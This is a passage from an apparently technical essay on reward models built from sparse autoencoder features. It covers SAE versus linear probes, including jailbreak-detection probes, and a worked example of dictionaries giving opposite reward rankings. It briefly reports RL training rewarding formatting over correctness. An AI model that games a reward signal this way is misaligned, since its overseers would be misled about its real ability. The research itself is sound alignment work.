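The table doesn't show whether reward models built on different dictionaries rate particular answers similarly, since two models can both score 63 while favoring different answers. Movva and colleagues compared their two seeds by matching descriptions of the latents, and most had a close counterpart. But two latents with the same description can respond differently to a new answer.

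None of the four projects shows that human values are sparse in a learned dictionary. The paper on SARM mentions no penalty that would push its weights to zero. *SparseRM*'s head combines 256 numbers, nearly all of them non-zero for any answer. The reward in *What's In My Human Feedback?* depends on few features because the dictionary has few, and it misses about a third of what a black-box model can predict.

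A readable head also doesn't fully explain the reward. In SARM, the terms wᵢzᵢ add up exactly to the reward, which explains the last step of the calculation but not why those latents were active. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared two ways of finding which parts of a reward model matter. One splits the reward into a contribution from each part, and the other intervenes on each part and measures the effect. The average rank correlations between the two were −0.26 and −0.03 in two reward models without SAEs, so a part's apparent contribution was no guide to its measured effect.

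### Sparse latents against ordinary probes

If SAE latents are the concepts a network really uses, they should help a learner that has little data or faces unfamiliar cases. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* with probes, small classifiers that predict a property of a text from a model's activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or logical entailment. For the SAE probes, they picked the latents that differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression on them with an L1 penalty.

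Their comparison simulates someone who tries five ordinary methods, including logistic regression on the raw activations, and keeps whichever does best on validation data. It then tests whether adding SAE probes to these methods improves the final results. With plenty of data, the SAE probes won on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them made the average result slightly worse. They brought no meaningful average gain when there were few examples or when one class was rare. In a direct comparison on mislabelled data, they did no better than ordinary logistic regression.

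On eight tasks where the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, for example by being in another language, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression. Removing latents that looked irrelevant improved the results on two of these tasks, so some of the latents probably reflected coincidental patterns in the training data.

In the same year, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported similar results for detecting harmful requests. They trained probes on some jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training) and tested them on others. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect on the new jailbreaks, with an AUC of 0.999. Probes using about 20 SAE latents did nearly as well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on the new ones. The team had expected the opposite, and decided to make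 basic SAE research a lower priority.

They offer several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts. The SAE may have missed some directions or learned others badly. It may also represent accidental patterns just as cleanly as real ones, so that making a probe sparse does not favor the real ones. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction provide direct evidence of missing information, since they lost less than 0.003 AUC on familiar requests but 0.04 to 0.05 on new ones.

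I would not infer from this that SAEs are useless for reward models, since recognising a harmful request differs from predicting what people prefer.

Smith and colleagues also found the latents useful for finding a fault in the data. One latent that responded to question marks separated the two classes suspiciously well, because only the harmless examples contained questions. Kantamneni and colleagues could find similar faults with simpler methods.

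Later work has used other kinds of feature as rewards. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemma 3 12B to recognise false claims and good corrections, and rewarded the model for correcting itself. The full system, which also monitors answers and picks the best of 32 corrections, produced 58% fewer hallucinations. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place. The probes ran on the original model's activations, so training could not raise the reward by changing how the trained model represents truth.

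In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) wrote down their features instead of learning them. They used a language model to help turn Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 items, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. Other language models scored answers on 89 of these, and the reward was a weighted sum of the scores. Changing the weights on political argument shifted the trained models' politics, even on topics left out of training. Because the features were chosen explicitly, they are easy to dispute.

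### The same choices, opposite rankings

Suppose a person compares replies to questions about home repairs. Each reply contains g useful steps and s safety warnings, and every reply with warnings also has steps. In every pair, the first reply has two more steps and one more warning than the second, and the person chooses the first 88% of the time, which again corresponds to a reward gap of 2.

Let the hidden state be g·a₁ + s·a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are directions of length 1 at right angles. The same hidden state has another exact description:

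g·a₁ + s·a₂ = (g + s)·a₁ + s·(a₂ − a₁)

Dictionary A contains a₁ and a₂, and its first latent counts the steps. Dictionary B contains a₁ and a₂ − a₁, and its first latent counts steps and warnings together. Both dictionaries reconstruct every reply perfectly with the same number of active latents, so the training objective of a TopK SAE doesn't favor either. This is the same ambiguity as with "pet" and "dog". A language model asked to label the first latent might well write "practical guidance" in both cases.

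Suppose we then fit a head with a light L1 penalty. In dictionary A, the first latent differs by 2 between the replies and the second by 1, so the way to get a gap of 2 with the smallest penalty is to put a weight of 1 on the first. In dictionary B, the first latent differs by 3, so the smallest penalty comes from a weight of 2/3 on it. (Rescaling B's second direction to length 1 doesn't change this.) Both rewards have one non-zero weight and fit the data equally well.

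For a new question, reply X has five steps and one warning, while reply Y has three steps and six warnings.

| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | g | ⅔(g + s) |
| Reply X | 5 | 4 |
| Reply Y | 3 | 6 |
| Predicted chance that the person prefers X | 88% | 12% |

An L2 penalty doesn't remove the disagreement. It gives X a 40% chance with dictionary A and a 6% chance with dictionary B.

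Training a language model against these rewards would magnify the difference. Developers usually maximise the reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original model. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anatomy of Post-Training* that the ideal result multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), up to a constant. If X and Y start out equally likely and β is 0.5, training makes X about 55 times as likely as Y under A's reward, and the ratio is reversed under B's.

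Training can also produce replies unlike any in the data. Suppose a reply has room for 12 sentences, each step takes three, each warning takes one, and every reply needs at least one step. The best reply under A's reward has four steps and no warnings, while the best under B's has one step and nine warnings. The person may well dislike both replies.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracks sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents while a model trains on mathematics problems. The latents that grew along with the reward mostly concerned paragraph breaks, headings and the layout of reasoning steps. After training on one set of problems, the model's accuracy on another set rose by 13 percentage points when the marking required the right answer format, but by only 3 points when the marking was more lenient.

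Bhalla and colleagues propose correcting a reward by subtracting a multiple of an unwanted feature's score. That would work here, since subtracting ⅔ of a point per warning from B's reward leaves ⅔g, which ranks replies by their steps alone. But a developer would first have to suspect that the reward was counting warnings, which they couldn't tell from the label "practical guidance".

### Choosing and testing the features

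A developer can often discover such a problem before collecting any choices by treating the prior as a distribution over reward functions and sampling from it. Suppose each sampled person's reward has one non-zero weight, equally likely to be on either latent and to be positive or negative, and the developer keeps only the people who would favour the first reply in the original pairs. With dictionary A, half of those people like steps and would choose X, and half like warnings and would choose Y. With dictionary B, half like steps and warnings together, half like warnings, and all of them would choose Y. The assumption that people care about one thing seems equally modest in both dictionaries, but in B it rules out anyone who wants only the steps.

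Drawing the samples takes almost no effort. Examining them takes much more, because someone has to think of revealing cases and judge whether the imaginary people are believable. That judgement is an opinion about people, but it is much easier to argue about than a penalty on 65,536 weights.

The dictionary may also lack a direction that matters. To allow for this, we can add a dense remainder to the reward:

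r = w·z + v·h, with the penalty λ₁Σ|wᵢ| + λ₂Σvⱼ²

The L2 penalty keeps the remainder small unless the choices require a larger one. The losses that Smith and colleagues measured in reconstructions suggest that they sometimes will. Developers should report how much of each reward gap comes from the remainder, because a list of latents explains little if the remainder accounts for most of the gap.

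The remainder also reintroduces whatever the restricted features excluded. When Gaebler and colleagues used preference labels with a gender bias, ordinary black-box reward models largely reproduced the bias, while the reward based on written items reproduced much less of it. A remainder strong enough to learn a neglected value can also learn a prejudice, and there is no mathematical way to tell the two apart.

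SAEs trained with different seeds share only some of their latents, so it makes sense to refit the reward on several dictionaries of different seeds and sizes and report the range of predictions for each new pair. For X and Y, that range would be 12% to 88%, which is a good reason not to train on either ranking yet. The dictionaries should be compared by their predictions, because two dictionaries can support the same reward with different latents, or different rewards with latents that have the same labels.

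For SARM, training the SAE took 40 GPU-hours and training the reward model took another 40 on faster hardware, so ten dictionaries would take about ten times as much compute. With a frozen language model, as in *SparseRM*, refitting the head takes little compute. Disagreement between dictionaries is stronger evidence of a problem than agreement is of its absence, because ten SAEs of the same design, trained on the same text, may all miss the same thing.

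When the two dictionaries give different rewards, we can ask people questions to decide between them. If one of the rewards is right, five answers to questions like X or Y would typically favour it by about 2,000 to 1. Movva and colleagues found some evidence that targeted questions help. They adjusted a reward model to individual annotators who differed in whether they preferred paragraphs or bulleted lists. With only a few examples per person, those chosen for a strong contrast on that feature helped more than random ones.

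Such questions take people's time, and some will be hard to answer sensibly. Replies on which two reward models disagree strongly may be strange, and people may judge them unreliably. The answers can also distinguish only between the rewards that the developer thought to compare. For example, neither reward matches the preferences of someone who wants plenty of steps and exactly one warning.

The choice between dictionaries shouldn't depend on reconstruction error, which is zero for both A and B. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the same team as the 113-task comparison, warns that reconstruction may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about. A better test is to hold out a whole kind of case. For example, a developer could fit each reward on questions about home repairs and test it on questions about medicines, and include an ordinary head on the hidden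 state in the comparison.

This uses labelled data that could have gone into training, and the developer has to guess which changes will matter. A dictionary that transfers from repairs to medicines may still fail to transfer to money. As with "grue", no test covers every condition, but a developer can vary the ones that seem most likely to matter.

### A prior over dictionaries

Instead of choosing one dictionary, we could average over many:

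P(r) = Σ_D P(D)·P(r given D)

A reward is then probable if it is simple in many dictionaries, or in a few that we consider very likely. This is less fragile than relying on a single dictionary, but we still have to choose P(D).

Even with equal weights, the result depends on which dictionaries are included. If A and B have equal weight, a quarter of the imaginary people who favoured the first reply in the original pairs would choose X, because half would with A and none would with B. Adding a third dictionary, whose first latent counts each warning twice, and weighting all three equally lowers the figure to a sixth.

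There are infinitely many such dictionaries, one for each number c in g + c·s. The first latent favours X when c is below 0.4. The probability of this is 40% if we spread probability evenly over c from 0 to 1, but 16% if we spread it evenly over c². Weighting dictionaries by description length would avoid choosing between c and c², but we would need to choose a programming language for the descriptions. Training SAEs with many random seeds also produces a kind of weighting over dictionaries, which depends on the design of the SAE, the training text and the distribution of the starting weights.

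So a prior over dictionaries also needs a representation, and so would a prior over such priors. We can stop at any level, but we still have to justify our choice there. For X and Y, the regress matters much less than it seems to, because a few answers from the person will decide between the two rewards under any prior that gives both a reasonable probability. It matters most for questions that nobody can ask people in time, such as how to treat a technology that doesn't exist yet.
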